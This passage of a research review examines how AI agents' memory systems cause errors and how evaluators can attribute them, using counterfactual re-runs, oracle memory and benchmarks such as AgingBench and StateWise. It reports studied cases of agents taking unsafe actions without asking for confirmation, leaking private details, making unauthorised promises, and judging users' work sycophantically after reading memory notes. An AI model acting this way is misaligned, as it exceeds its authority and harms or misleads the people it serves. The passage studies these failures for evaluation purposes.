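Liang and colleagues also studied notes that contain nothing the later task needs. In some sessions, a user described a painful event, such as losing a pet, and asked for kindness. In others, the user was frustrated after a setback, such as a failed exam, because earlier feedback had offered reassurance instead of pointing out errors. After each session, the model wrote a note about the user, which it read in a new session before judging the user's work.

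The requests for kindness made the models more lenient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed the error in 29.3% of incorrect maths solutions, up from 22.0% without memory. All five Claude models also became more likely to prefer the weaker of two poems when the user had written it. The complaints about feedback had the opposite effect. Sonnet 5 asserted flaws in sound arguments 64.5% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 60.5% of the time. Without memory, no Claude model had done so more than 4% of the time. There were only 40 sound arguments, but an increase this large is hard to explain by chance.

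From each note, the evaluator can predict the direction of the model's judgement but not a specific value. With only two poems to choose from, every wrong choice matches the prediction that the model will favour the user's poem. Sonnet 5 chose the user's weaker poem 52.5% of the time without memory and 84.0% of the time with a note. If the notes only moved choices towards the user's poem, 62.5% of the matches would have occurred without them. For the sound arguments, the equivalent share is at most about 6%. An evaluator who read every match as contamination would therefore be wrong about most of the poem matches, though right about most of the argument matches.

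Comparing rates with and without the note shows the size of its overall effect. Repeated runs can estimate how much the note changed the odds for each pair of poems, but no design change can show which individual poem choices it caused.

### Whether choosing a fact is reasoning

One could object that memory errors and reasoning errors are not separate. An agent that has the terms for both Alder and Birch in its context must decide which apply, and that decision is reasoning. On this view, using Birch's rate is a reasoning error.

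A match can't show whether the agent lost track of the right fact or misjudged which fact applied, so the evaluator still doesn't know whether to improve the memory or the model's judgement about when a memory applies. But contamination and reasoning failure, as defined here, differ in which facts went into the answer, regardless of which ability failed. For example, an agent that bills Alder at Birch's rate has used the wrong facts, so better arithmetic won't correct the bill.

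Liang and colleagues separate these possibilities to some extent by comparing notes with full transcripts. A transcript keeps the conditions under which a request was made, which a note can lose. If an agent reads the transcript and still applies the request too widely, it has misused the memory. In their test, a user doing minor coding chores told the agent to stop asking for confirmation. The agent then faced high-stakes tasks from everyday life where it had good reason to ask. Sonnet 4.6 went ahead without asking in 0.4% of runs with no memory, 33.7% with the transcript and 79.0% with its own notes.

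The transcript result shows that an agent can misuse a memory that has lost no information. The rest of the gap doesn't necessarily measure what the notes lost, because a short note may also influence an agent more than a long transcript does. Even notes that a judge model rated as narrower led to unsafe actions in 79.1% of runs, compared with 86.0% for the broadest.

Fan and colleagues also argued that if outdated answers come from weak reasoning, more reasoning should correct them. To test this, they gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash 50 questions from LongMemEval, with all the relevant sessions in the prompt, and ran it with and without written reasoning. Accuracy was 84% without it and 76% with it (p = 0.34).

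The test is too small to show whether reasoning helps or hurts accuracy. The two settings differed on only ten questions, where reasoning corrected three errors and introduced seven. Ten tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly 34% of the time. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 20 percentage points to a gain of 4. This makes a large benefit unlikely, but it can't distinguish harm from no effect or a small benefit. The model had also made only eight errors without reasoning, and some of those may have been unrelated to outdated facts. If the settings continued to disagree on a fifth of the questions, a test would need about 240 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8 points.

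Fan and colleagues also found that accuracy rose when a prompt made the model list each relevant change in order before answering. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the average gain on LongMemEval across six memory and search systems was 21 percentage points. But the gain was 19 points with a control prompt that asked the model to extract relevant information without tracing the changes. Listing changes and working out which still hold also takes reasoning, so this result doesn't rule out reasoning as a cause of the original errors.

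A case from Fan and colleagues shows how hard it can be to classify a single error. A user has three fish tanks, one of which comes up only once, in a question about plants. The user later asks how many tanks there are, including the one for a friend's child. The model answers 3 with reasoning off and 2 with it on. Fan and colleagues call the wrong answer a failure to keep track of the facts, but the model could also have found all three tanks and miscounted. Asking it to name the tanks would help, because the list would show whether it had missed one.

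### Questions with no single right answer

Sometimes stored facts conflict and nothing shows which one applies. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* contains 541 such cases. In some, a preference depends on a context that the question leaves out. In others, the user keeps changing a habit, or two sources disagree. For example, a user asks which documents to gather for an insurance claim, but a written policy calls for an individual claim while an unverified verbal exception allows a joint one.

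These questions have no correct answer, so the benchmark grades behaviour instead. Two judge models give each response up to four points for each of five qualities, including whether it notices the conflict, matches its confidence to the evidence and asks for the missing information. Even when given all the relevant memories, the best of five models scored below 15 out of 20. Every model scored lowest on asking for the missing information.

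A function that always returns one value would misjudge these cases. The evaluator could add a rule, such as trusting the latest record, the most common value or a preferred source, but the function would then return an answer that the evidence doesn't support. Choosing the most common value would also result in a tie in 28% of the cases that depend on context. The scoring program would treat one defensible answer as correct and another as contamination, and it would give no credit to an agent that sensibly asked the user which one applied. The function should be able to return "undetermined", and the program should accept a relevant question to the user as correct.

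The memory system can also hide the conflict. In the same study, Letta preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and MemOS in 46.2%. An agent that receives only one side has no reason to ask a question, so it may give a confident answer that looks like poor judgement. The evaluator can recognise this as forgetting only by checking which records the agent received.

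## Running the agent again with memory removed, corrupted or replaced

If an agent that is asked about Alder replies $912, a neighbour match shows that the figure fits Birch's terms, but not how the agent arrived at it. To find out whether having Birch's session in memory causes errors, the evaluator has to change the memory, keep everything else the same and run the agent again. Repeated runs can show that the agent goes wrong more often when Birch is in memory, but because agents vary from run to run, they can't show which of the errors Birch caused.

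### Four memory conditions

Four versions of the memory are useful.

- *Full memory* contains every session, including Alder's and Birch's.
- *No memory* contains none, which shows how often the agent answers $912 anyway. If the question makes no sense without Alder's terms, the evaluator can put them in the prompt, which makes this an isolated run.
- *Neighbour removed* contains everything except Birch's session.
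- *Neighbour replaced* has a placebo session where Birch's was. This could be a project at $70 an hour with 5% off, for which 12 hours cost $798.

Comparing full memory with no memory measures all of memory's effects, good and bad. Yang and colleagues' runs with and without a planted convention are closer to the third condition, since only one interaction differs. Removing a session also shortens the memory and gives the search fewer records to choose from. Replacing the session keeps the memory's length and the number of records about the same, so any change in the answers is more likely to come from the content of Birch's session.

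Removing a session may leave its information in memory if the memory system writes summaries. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that read two emails about severance pay, one promising an employee £15,000 and the other promising a different employee £25,000. The system stored a range of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff, and the agent later told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting either email would leave the summary in place. The evaluator can avoid this by rebuilding the memory from the remaining sessions, although the system may then store those sessions differently.

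A run without memory must also contain nothing left over from earlier runs. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), a test of reusable instructions for agents, gives each memory-free run a new session, a new working folder and an empty memory area. Runs share no history or cache folders, and no output from one run goes into the next. The working folder matters because agents can use files they find there. In Hsu and colleagues' study, two agents used old compiled files that happened to be in the workspace.

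### What re-runs add to matches

The table shows how the evidence combines when the evaluator runs the Alder question many times, first with Birch in memory and then with the $70 project in its place.

| Answers with Birch | Answers with the placebo session | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Often $912 | Nearly always $864 | Birch's facts caused the errors |
| Often $912 | Often $798 | The agent uses whichever rival terms are in memory |
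| Often $912 | Still often $912 | Something else produces $912, such as a common slip or a saved file |
| Often wrong, with no match | Nearly always $864 | Birch's session caused the errors, but through a slip, a habit or a mixture with no reference answer |
| Often wrong, with no match | Wrong just as often | The errors don't depend on Birch, so forgetting or bad reasoning is more likely |

In the second row, the matches show that the agent is mixing up its projects. An evaluator who only counted right and wrong answers would see no change and might conclude that Birch was harmless. In the third row, the matches alone would look like contamination. In the fourth, an evaluator without the re-runs would probably blame the agent's reasoning.

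### Corrupting or removing one record

*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 150 coding cases in which the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, relied on stored records about a project. In 125 cases the agent had to carry out an operation, and in the other 25 the right decision was to stop. A record might list a branch of the code as unprotected. If the team has since protected the branch, an agent that trusts the record may overwrite the shared history when it should submit its changes for review.

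They ran each case with the relevant record correct, corrupted or removed, and kept the other records, the task and the workspace the same.

| Relevant record | Correct and safe | Unsafe action | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% | 19.3% |
| Corrupted | 38.7% | 42.7% | 18.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% | 45.3% |

Corrupting one record cut success by 42 percentage points, and unsafe actions replaced almost all of the lost successes. Removing the record prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent then lacked a fact it needed and failed in other ways. An evaluator who compared only these two conditions would see a difference of about 7 points in success and might conclude that the corrupted record hardly mattered. Measuring the harm it caused requires a comparison with runs in which the record is correct.

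Peng and colleagues set three conditions for blaming a failure on a record. The record must be wrong, outdated or outside its scope. The agent must choose a different action when the record is replaced with the correct version. The action it originally took must have led to a wrong or unsafe result.

The repair system, also called StateWise, looks for such records before the agent acts. It removes or changes one record at a time, has the agent plan again and checks whether the proposed operation, its target or its details change. This takes less work than a full re-run because the agent proposes an action without carrying it out. The system then checks the influential records against the project or asks the developer, and corrects any that are wrong. With this system, the agent succeeded in 93.3% of cases when starting from corrupted records, compared with 80.7% when it had correct records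 and no checks, so some of the improvement must come from catching other errors.

### Swapping memories between users

Researchers can also break the link between a question and the memories that go with it without removing those memories. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chat models use stored facts about a user in answers where they don't belong, such as school experiences in medical advice. The models received the memories as a list in their instructions. A question counted as a failure if at least one of three responses misused a memory, and the median failure rate across 18 models was 53%.

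As a control, Pulipaka and colleagues kept the questions from 50 of their test cases but replaced each case's memories with those from another randomly chosen case. Failure rates ranged from 4% to 59.5% before the swap and from 2% to 20% after it, falling by a factor of 2 to 12 depending on the model. The models still had a list of memories to read, so the drop came mainly from the change in their content.

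The size of the drop partly reflects how the researchers built the benchmark. They searched automatically for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, so the swap broke up pairs selected because they caused failures. The result is good evidence that the pairing mattered in these cases, but it doesn't show how much leakage memory causes in ordinary conversations. The swap also changed every memory at once, so it can't identify which memory was responsible.

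An answer can also match a memory without the model having read it. In another control, five models answered questions that tested whether they defer to a user's stored beliefs, but with the memories switched off. Their average failure rate was still about 30%. Some of these answers probably flattered the user even without the memories. But the judge model could still see the stored beliefs, so it may have marked an answer as deferring to a belief that the answering model had never read.

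### Putting a record back

In *RoutePrism*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting and added a useful step: they restored what they had removed. A memory system with limited space may group similar records and keep only the last one to arrive, so processing the same records in reverse order can preserve different facts. In one case, one order kept a user's description of the joy of making a budget with friends. The other kept a later record about different financial activities, which couldn't answer a question about the budget.

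One experiment tested whether the lost record mattered by giving the model four versions of the prompt, with the record present, absent, restored, or replaced by one that didn't support the answer. All four versions had the same number of records and the same length. On 24 questions from LongMemEval-S, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 1.000 with the record, 0.000 without it, 1.000 with it restored, and 0.042 (one question) with the replacement.

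Results this clear are possible only when a single session contains all the information required for the answer. On 33 multiple-choice questions from another benchmark, Luna scored 0.875, 0.210, 0.881 and 0.280 in the same four conditions. The effect also depends on the model. For the small model Qwen3-8B, restoring the record on these questions raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero.

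The same sequence can test for contamination. Answers of $912 should be common with Birch in memory, become rare when the evaluator removes it, and become common again when the evaluator restores it. They should stay rare when a different session of the same length replaces Birch. If the error returns with Birch, it is less likely that the earlier drop came from something else that changed between the first two batches of runs, such as a model update.

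### Fixed snapshots and an unreliable judge

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used re-runs to study whether an office assistant commits more safety violations, such as leaking private details or making promises it has no authority to make, as its memory grows. They ran agents with and without memory through 1,867 emails from an Enron mailbox, covering the period when the energy company was approaching collapse. Violations accumulated in both cases because the emails became more numerous and more sensitive, so counting violations over time would not have isolated the effect of memory.

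They therefore froze the memory after every 200 interactions and put the same 40 requests to each frozen copy, without saving the exchanges. The agent also answered each request with no memory. A violation counted as caused by memory if a judge model flagged the response with memory but not the one without, and the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record. On two sets of invented emails, the rate of these violations rose to 30–50% for several systems that search their whole history. For a system that keeps only recent material, the rate often stayed at 10–20%.

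These figures are too high because the judge often wrongly labelled violations as caused by memory. A person checked 855 pairs of responses and agreed with only 81 of the judge's 161 memory labels. In the set about a university registrar, 42 of the 59 labels were wrong.

- *The information came from the request.* A pharmacy's message mentioned another patient's heart treatment. The agent named that patient in its reply, and the judge called it a leak from memory.
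- *The leak didn't exist.* The judge objected that a response referred to a patient called Thomas Davis. His test results were in memory, but the response never mentioned him.
- *The information belonged to the user.* A student asked about his own graduation, and the agent used his own record to answer.
- *The judge was inconsistent.* The agent made the same unauthorised promises with and without memory, but the judge flagged only the response with memory.

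The last error is especially harmful in a paired test, because it makes two equivalent responses look like an effect of memory.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's errors inflate the rate by the same amount at every memory size, so the upward trend is real. But in their own figures, the judge wrongly flagged 17% of the safe responses written with memory and only 5% of those written without. If more retrieved text leads to more false alarms, part of the trend could come from the judge's errors.

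A separate experiment did not need a judge model. Coding agents had a fixed note in memory that described an unsafe way of doing a task, along with up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of unrelated work. A program searched everything the agents produced for planted passwords and similar secrets. Leaks became more common as the amount of unrelated work grew, in all seven combinations of model and platform. Tests with two reference answers can also work without a judge model.

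### Telling an effect from chance

One changed outcome is weak evidence that changing the memory had an effect, because outcomes also vary from run to run. *One Run Is Not Enough* (Renor, 2026) tested whether reminding a small coding agent of its last finding helped it. Over the first 48 tasks, the agent solved 29 with the reminder and 25 without, but over all 98 tasks, it solved 47 with the reminder and 48 without. Simply running the same task twice changed the outcome about one time in five.

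*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) also shows that memory may not be the cause when an agent with memory fails a task it solved without it. On average, the paper's memory systems failed between 15 and 21 tasks that were solved in runs without memory, but when two sets of runs without memory were compared, each also failed about 18 tasks that the other solved. In 87 cases, an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all four runs without memory, and only one of those cases contained a harmful use of memory.

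Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) therefore use a stricter rule in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*. They consider a failure only if the agent solved the task in all three runs without memory. A judge model then finds the point where the failed run departs from a successful one. It may attribute the failure to memory only if the agent's reasoning referred to a stored lesson, or if following steps from a lesson took the agent off the successful path.

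Of 355 failures that passed the first part of the rule, 171 had no link to memory. In the other 184, the agent had followed a lesson.

- 70 lessons were wrong.
- 41 were sound but didn't apply to the task.
- 45 did apply, but the agent misused them.
- 28 were sound, but memory contained a better one.

The second group resembles contamination. In one example, the agent had learned to reply by text when a contact asks for information. It then sent a confirmation that nobody had requested, and the extra message made the task fail. The third group is closer to reasoning failure, since the agent had the right material. Comparing success rates would not have separated the groups.

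Lee and colleagues also measured the background failure rate. They took the tasks that the agent had solved in at least two of three runs without memory and ran each one three more times, again without memory. The agent failed in 9.7% of these new runs. If an agent with a memory system fails 9.7% of previously solved tasks, the memory may have done no harm.

Three successes are a fairly weak filter. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will pass it about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51) and then fail the next run one time in five, whatever is in memory. Ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row. The second part of the rule therefore matters, but the judge can assess only what the agent wrote down, which may not be what drove its choice. *MemDev-Bench* (2026) applies a similar method to coding agents. It starts from 76 tasks solved in all three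 runs without memory and attributes a failure to memory only where memory visibly shaped the failing decision or edit. Across five memory systems, 115 failed runs met this criterion.

Another approach is to compare how much answers differ between conditions with how much they differ within one. Xu and colleagues calculate

*D* = *H*₁ − *H*₂

where *H*₁ is the chance that two answers differ when they come from different conditions, and *H*₂ is the average chance that they differ when they come from the same one. Suppose that with Birch in memory the agent answers $864 in 60% of runs and $912 in 40%. With Birch removed, it answers $864 in 95% and $960 in 5%. Then *H*₁ is 0.43, *H*₂ is about 0.29 and *D* is about 0.14. If memory made no difference, *D* would average zero however erratic the agent was.

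Counting matches to the reference answer instead of all errors can also reduce the number of runs needed, because it excludes unrelated errors. Suppose the agent answers $912 in 8 of 20 runs with Birch and 1 of 20 without. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. If the agent also makes six unrelated errors in each condition, the total errors are 14 and 7, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance nearly 6% of the time.

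### What else changes with the memory

Birch's session may contain something that the Alder question needs, such as the sales tax rate. Removing the whole session could then cause a new error while preventing the old one. The evaluator can avoid this by changing only the fact in dispute. Changing Birch's rate from $95 to $85 lowers the counterfactual answer from $912 to $816. If the agent's wrong answer also changes from $912 to $816, the agent is almost certainly using Birch's rate.

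Even irrelevant text can affect the result, as the growing number of leaks in Al-Tawaha and colleagues' second experiment shows. Matching the length of the prompts helps, but the filler can itself change the result. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) added a note with no useful content to agents' histories. The note made no clear difference on one benchmark but raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate by 7 percentage points on another.

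How a replacement session is produced also matters. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested agents whose earlier experience had gone out of date. They succeeded 46% of the time when they had done the earlier task themselves, but 88% when the researchers had written a history of it that included a step for checking the result, which the agents copied. Using the handwritten history would have revealed only about a fifth of the harm. So if the agent worked through Birch's session itself, it should also work through the placebo session itself.

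An error can also have two causes, each sufficient by itself. If another project has the same terms as Birch, deleting either project's session alone may leave the answer at $912. The evaluator would then rule out both sessions unless a third run removed them together. With ten sessions there are 45 pairs to try, so it makes sense to start with the sessions whose counterfactual answers match the error. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) report that their method, Counterfactual Composition Testing, identified the memory entry responsible for a failure in 87.5% of cases with no false alarms.

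A similar problem arises when the agent would have made an error even without memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues exclude cases in which both responses are unsafe, which is cautious but may miss some of memory's effects. Reference answers can reveal some of these effects. If the agent answers $960 in an isolated run and $912 with full memory, both answers are wrong, but memory has changed the error.

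Cleaning the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done. Suppose it saved a draft invoice for $912 before the evaluator deleted Birch's session. In the re-run, it may find the draft and answer $912 again, which would make it look as if Birch's session hadn't caused the original answer.

Pakhomov and colleagues studied this kind of mismatch by stopping agents partway through a task and editing their histories. In one test, the agent was filling in a plan, such as a week of meals, and had entered a wrong value. Agents that continued from the unedited history got 50% of the next few entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history to show the agent entering the correct value but left the wrong one in the plan, the figure fell to 44%. When they left the error visible and added a note with the correction, agents got 66% right, compared with 51% when the note had no useful content.

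In another test, they varied whether the agent's change to a database was present and whether a message told the agent that the change had worked. When the change was missing, agents completed 45% of tasks after a message reporting failure and 28% after one reporting success. When the change was present, they completed 38% after the failure message and 49% after the success message. The messages also differed in other details, which may account for some of the gap. But whether the same message helped or hurt depended on the database, so an evaluator who changes the memory between runs also has to restore files and databases to the same starting point.

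## Supplying correct memory one stage at a time

Removing or replacing a session can show that it caused errors, but not whether the memory system stored the right fact badly, failed to find it, or passed it to a model that misused it. To locate the failing stage, an evaluator can give the agent *oracle memory*, correct material that replaces what its memory system would have produced. If the agent then answers correctly, the fault probably lay in the part the evaluator replaced.

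The simplest version replaces every memory stage's output at once. In MemProbe, Ding and Wu gave the answering model only clean, relevant evidence, and it answered 93.3% of questions correctly. When the evidence for a change came in two parts, the model was still right 89.6% of the time. It could evidently reason from the facts, so most errors on these questions began earlier. But replacing everything at once doesn't distinguish bad storage from bad search, so the evaluator has to replace each stage's output separately.

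### AgingBench

*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) presents AgingBench, a benchmark that does this for memories that grow over many sessions. A script plants facts about the user in conversations, along with similar facts about other people. In one history, the user mentions in an early session that their library membership number is 46912. Later sessions contain 12 rival numbers, including an uncle's (98723) and a cousin's (55834). The agent must then give the user's own number. A program compares the answer with the correct number and with every rival, so each rival serves as a counterfactual answer.

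Rivals mislead agents. Naive RAG, one of the systems tested, stores the raw conversation and searches it. With GPT-4o mini, its accuracy on such facts fell from 95% after 8 sessions to 58% after 50. The agent rarely said it didn't know, and increasingly gave someone else's value.

Zhu and colleagues ask the same questions under different conditions to find which stage causes the errors. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the arithmetic.

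| Condition | What the agent receives | Invented accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Whatever its own memory system stores and finds | 0.58 |
| P2 | Every stored record that contains the right value or a rival | 0.78 |
| P3 | The original messages that state the right value and its rivals | 0.90 |
| P3gold | The original messages that state the right value only | 0.97 |

The agent receives the oracle material through its usual channel. If it normally searches its memory, the search tool returns the oracle records for any query. In P2 and P3, no label marks the correct value.

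P2 corrects the search but keeps the agent's own records, and P3 corrects both. The error at each stage is the accuracy gained by replacing it:

- Retrieval: *R* = Acc(P2) − Acc(P1) = 0.78 − 0.58 = 0.20
- Writing: *W* = Acc(P3) − Acc(P2) = 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12
- Use: *U* = 1 − Acc(P3) = 1 − 0.90 = 0.10

The three values add up to 0.42, the agent's full error rate in P1. P3gold then splits *U* into two parts:

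- Telling the answer from its rivals: *D* = Acc(P3gold) − Acc(P3) = 0.97 − 0.90 = 0.07
- Using the answer alone: *U*₀ = 1 − Acc(P3gold) = 1 − 0.97 = 0.03

*D* comes closest to contamination at the point of use. In the consultancy example, P3 would show the agent both Alder's and Birch's terms, and P3gold only Alder's. An agent that bills $912 in P3 and $864 in P3gold has confused the projects, even though P3 included all the terms it needed. *U*₀ is closer to reasoning failure, because the agent errs even when shown only the right facts.

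Naive RAG keeps every message, so its *W* should be zero. Any other value would point to a fault in the test.

Some systems have no search step and put their whole memory in the prompt, so P2 doesn't apply to them. For these, Zhu and colleagues check whether the right value appears in the memory. If it does, they count a retrieval error, and if not, a writing error. This rule can assign an error to the wrong stage. In one history, the user was loyal to a cosmetics brand called VelvetEssence, but the agent's notes described it as a preferred store. When asked about cosmetics, the agent named a brand that someone else liked. The right name was still in memory, so this would count as a retrieval error under the rule, although the mistake began when the agent wrote its notes.

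### The same wrong answer from six systems

A case from AgingBench shows what stage replacement adds to a neighbour match. A user's budget app, PennyTrack, works with ZephyrBank. In later sessions, the user mentions that someone called Alex has an app, CoinWatch, that works with StarlingBank. When GPT-6 Luna was asked which bank the user's app works with, six of seven memory systems led it to answer StarlingBank.

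The six errors need different repairs, although a comparison of answers would attribute them all to contamination. Three of the systems, including Naive RAG, answered correctly in P2, so better retrieval would have fixed their errors. Naive RAG's search had returned the right bank but not the message saying that CoinWatch belonged to Alex. The message about StarlingBank began with "It", so it could be read as describing the user's own app.

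The other three systems needed better stored records. Mem0 had stored both apps, but nothing in its memory connected ZephyrBank to PennyTrack. The model still answered StarlingBank when given all of Mem0's relevant records, and answered correctly only when given the original messages. The other two systems had dropped ZephyrBank from their summaries, so no search could have found it.

### Lower bounds and negative values

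With GPT-6 Luna, *U* was only 2% or 3% after 50 sessions for each of six memory systems. *D* is normally no larger than *U*, so the model rarely confused the user's facts with other people's when it had clean evidence for both.

But evidence is rarely this clean in ordinary use. Zhu and colleagues also mixed the P3 messages into what the agent had read in P1. The error rate rose to 20% for Mem0 and to between 8% and 14% for four other systems, but stayed at 2% for Naive RAG. *U* is therefore a lower bound on how often the model misuses evidence. Some of this misuse can be counted as retrieval error in the stage values, because P2 removes distracting records as well as supplying missing ones.

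The form of the question also keeps *U* low. "Who is my current nutritionist?" makes it obvious which fact the agent needs. If the user instead asks for an email to the nutritionist, the agent has to work out that it needs the same fact. Accuracy fell when Zhu and colleagues used indirect requests like this one.

A stage value can be negative. P2 gives the agent every stored rival, including those its own search left out. If this lowered accuracy from 0.80 to 0.74, *R* would be −0.06. This would mean that the replacement did more harm than good, so *R* could not be read as a measure of retrieval errors. The other stage values would also be distorted, since *W* and *U* would add up to 0.26 although the agent got only 20% of the questions wrong.

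Replacing the agent's notes with the original messages can also do harm, since the notes may be easier to use. *GroupMemBench* (2026), a benchmark of group conversations, found that one system did better on a set of finance questions than its retrieval score predicted, because its notes combined information from several messages. Replacing such notes could make *W* negative.

Small negative values may be due to chance. In *Chain-of-Memory*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested their own memory system on LongMemEval. On questions that depend on a single session, GPT-4o mini answered 84.6% correctly with the system and 83.3% when given only the correct evidence, a difference of two questions out of 156. Zhu and colleagues report a "diagnostic anomaly" only when the whole 95% confidence interval is below zero.

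An accuracy difference of zero isn't conclusive either, because a replacement may correct five answers and spoil five others. Evaluators should therefore also count both kinds of change.

### Preferences an agent knows but doesn't act on

An agent may recall a fact when asked about it but ignore it when it matters. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) tests this with paired questions. One is directly about something the user has revealed, such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" The other is a request for something the fact should influence, such as a plan for a spring picnic.

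Mem0, with GPT-4o mini as the answering model, passed the direct test in about 1,800 of 3,000 cases, but in 722 of those it failed to apply the user's preference. Feng and colleagues reran these 722 cases with two kinds of oracle memory, first the conversation excerpt that revealed the preference and then a plain statement of it, such as "This user has a pollen allergy". They classified a case as a retrieval failure if the excerpt corrected the response, a comprehension failure if only the plain statement did, and an application failure if neither did.

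| How the user revealed the preference | Retrieval | Comprehension | Application | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said it directly | 48.7% | 34.8% | 16.5% | 273 |
| Mentioned it in passing | 11.3% | 69.6% | 19.0% | 168 |
| Implied it through behaviour | 24.9% | 60.9% | 14.2% | 281 |
| All three together | 30.7% | 53.0% | 16.2% | 722 |

Only the application failures are cases where a model did not use a preference it had been given explicitly. These failures made up about a sixth of the cases, regardless of how the user had revealed the preference.

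The comprehension figure is probably too high. Mem0 extracts facts from conversations when it stores them, and it had just answered a direct question about each of these preferences. So in many of the 383 comprehension failures, Mem0 may have held a usable record that its search didn't return for the picnic question. Supplying the raw conversation wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o mini would have to redo the extraction that Mem0 had already done. A condition like P2, which supplies Mem0's own record, would separate these retrieval failures from real comprehension failures.

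The test also needs a baseline, because Feng and colleagues selected cases that had failed once, and some might pass a second time by chance. Rerunning them with Mem0's ordinary memory would show how many do.

### Finding the first wrong step

Some answers depend on a chain of intermediate results, and an error in one spreads to everything calculated from it. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces a failure to a step whose result is wrong even though all its inputs are right. The benchmark generates histories from a script, and a program calculates the correct result of every step as well as the final answer.

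In their example, someone asks how many of Vera's three business trips go outside her home country. One trip was originally to a foreign city, but a later record moves it to a city in her own country. The correct answer is two, and the agent answers three. An evaluator could use the old booking to compute a counterfactual answer of three, but an agent that counted every trip would also answer three.

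Gao and colleagues work backwards from the wrong answer by asking about each step. The agent correctly gives Vera's home country, the list of trips and the countries of the other two trips, but it gives the wrong country for the changed trip. That step has two inputs, the trip's destination and the new city's country, and the agent gets both wrong. Neither input depends on an earlier step, so the search stops there.

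Each step of the larger question is posed as a smaller question and tested in two ways. First, the model answers it from the records that the memory system returned for the larger question. Then the memory system receives the smaller question as a new request. The results show three kinds of failure.

- An *ungathered* result is one that the system can supply when asked directly, but didn't supply when the larger question needed it. The new city's country is an example.
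- An *unretrievable* fact or rule is one that the system can't supply even when asked directly. The trip's destination is an example, because the system keeps returning the old booking.
- A *misderived* result is wrong even when asked for directly, although its inputs are right. This is the closest to a reasoning failure.

A wrong step may not have caused the wrong answer, so Gao and colleagues check by rebuilding the answer from the bottom up. They first use the agent's own answers to the direct questions. In Vera's case, this corrects the city's country, but the old destination remains and the count is still wrong. When they then replace the old destination with the right one, the count becomes two, so the outdated booking contributed to the wrong answer.

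They applied this method to four memory systems. Depending on the system, 61% to 85% of wrong answers involved an ungathered result and 9% to 30% involved a misderived one. (A wrong answer can involve more than one kind of error.) Rebuilding from the system's own direct answers corrected 33% to 52% of the errors for three of the systems, but only 9% for LightMem. Also supplying the correct facts raised LightMem's figure to 48%, which suggests its main problem was missing or wrong evidence.

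Even with the correct facts, 35% to 61% of the errors remained after rebuilding. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to how the model combined the results, but rebuilding may have added mistakes, because the same model answered 96% of the benchmark's questions correctly when it received all the supporting records at once. The sample was also small. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of 40 questions and 18 to 23 wrong answers per memory system, so one answer changes a figure by about 5 percentage points.

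### Why studies disagree about errors after retrieval

Studies often report the share of errors that occurred after the system had found the evidence, and this share varies widely. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that it was 61% to 62% for three memory systems used with Qwen3-8B, a small model. Their benchmark, *MemSyco-Bench*, tests whether agents give too much weight to a user's past views, for example by recommending the user's favourite laptop over one with better specifications.

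| Study | What it tested | Errors after successful retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Their own system on LongMemEval | 74.6% of 118 errors |
| Feng and colleagues | Mem0, on preferences it could recall | 69.2% of 722 errors |
| Xiang and colleagues | Mem0, A-MEM and LightMem on MemSyco-Bench | 61% to 62% of errors |
| *GroupMemBench* | Several memory systems on group conversations | At most 37% of errors |

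The 69.2% combines comprehension and application failures. *GroupMemBench* reports failures as shares of all questions, with 41% to 79% failing at retrieval and 7% to 24% failing after it. The 37% is the largest share of errors that could occur after retrieval, given those ranges.

Part of the disagreement comes from definitions. Suppose a search returns Alder's hourly rate but not the discount, and the agent bills $960. *GroupMemBench* counts a retrieval failure only when the search finds no supporting message, so it would count this as a reasoning failure. In their analysis of older benchmarks, Xiang and colleagues asked whether the search had found enough evidence for the answer, so they would count it as a retrieval failure. In the StarlingBank case, Naive RAG's search had found the right bank, so a study that looked only for the answer in the search results would attribute the error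 to the model. AgingBench attributes it to retrieval, because better retrieval corrected the answer.

The main source of errors also depends on the system. On LongMemEval and three other older benchmarks, Xiang and colleagues found that most errors occurred where the search had missed the evidence. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on LongMemEval with a system designed to improve how a model uses what it retrieves. They had labelled 88 errors as reasoning failures, and a second result supports that count: their Qwen3-32B model still got 91 questions wrong when given only the correct evidence.

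Fixing other errors automatically raises this figure, as it does the contamination share *c*, so a system with better retrieval has a larger share of later errors even if it makes no more of them. For example, *Mem2ActBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can fill in the details of a tool call from memory, found that a larger share of failures in stronger memory systems involved evidence that the agent had retrieved but not used, although missed evidence remained the largest category.

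An average can hide large differences between kinds of question. The three systems in MemSyco-Bench had almost the same overall share, but on questions where a user's memory conflicted with objective evidence, A-MEM's errors came after retrieval, while LightMem missed the relevant material on 95.7% of questions. Competing memories also seem to make it harder for the model to answer correctly. On questions about a changed preference, the model using Mem0 was right 53% of the time when the search returned only the new preference and 26% when it returned both the old and new preferences. These were different questions, so some of the gap may reflect their difficulty. AgingBench's *D* avoids this problem by asking the same questions with and without the competing memories.

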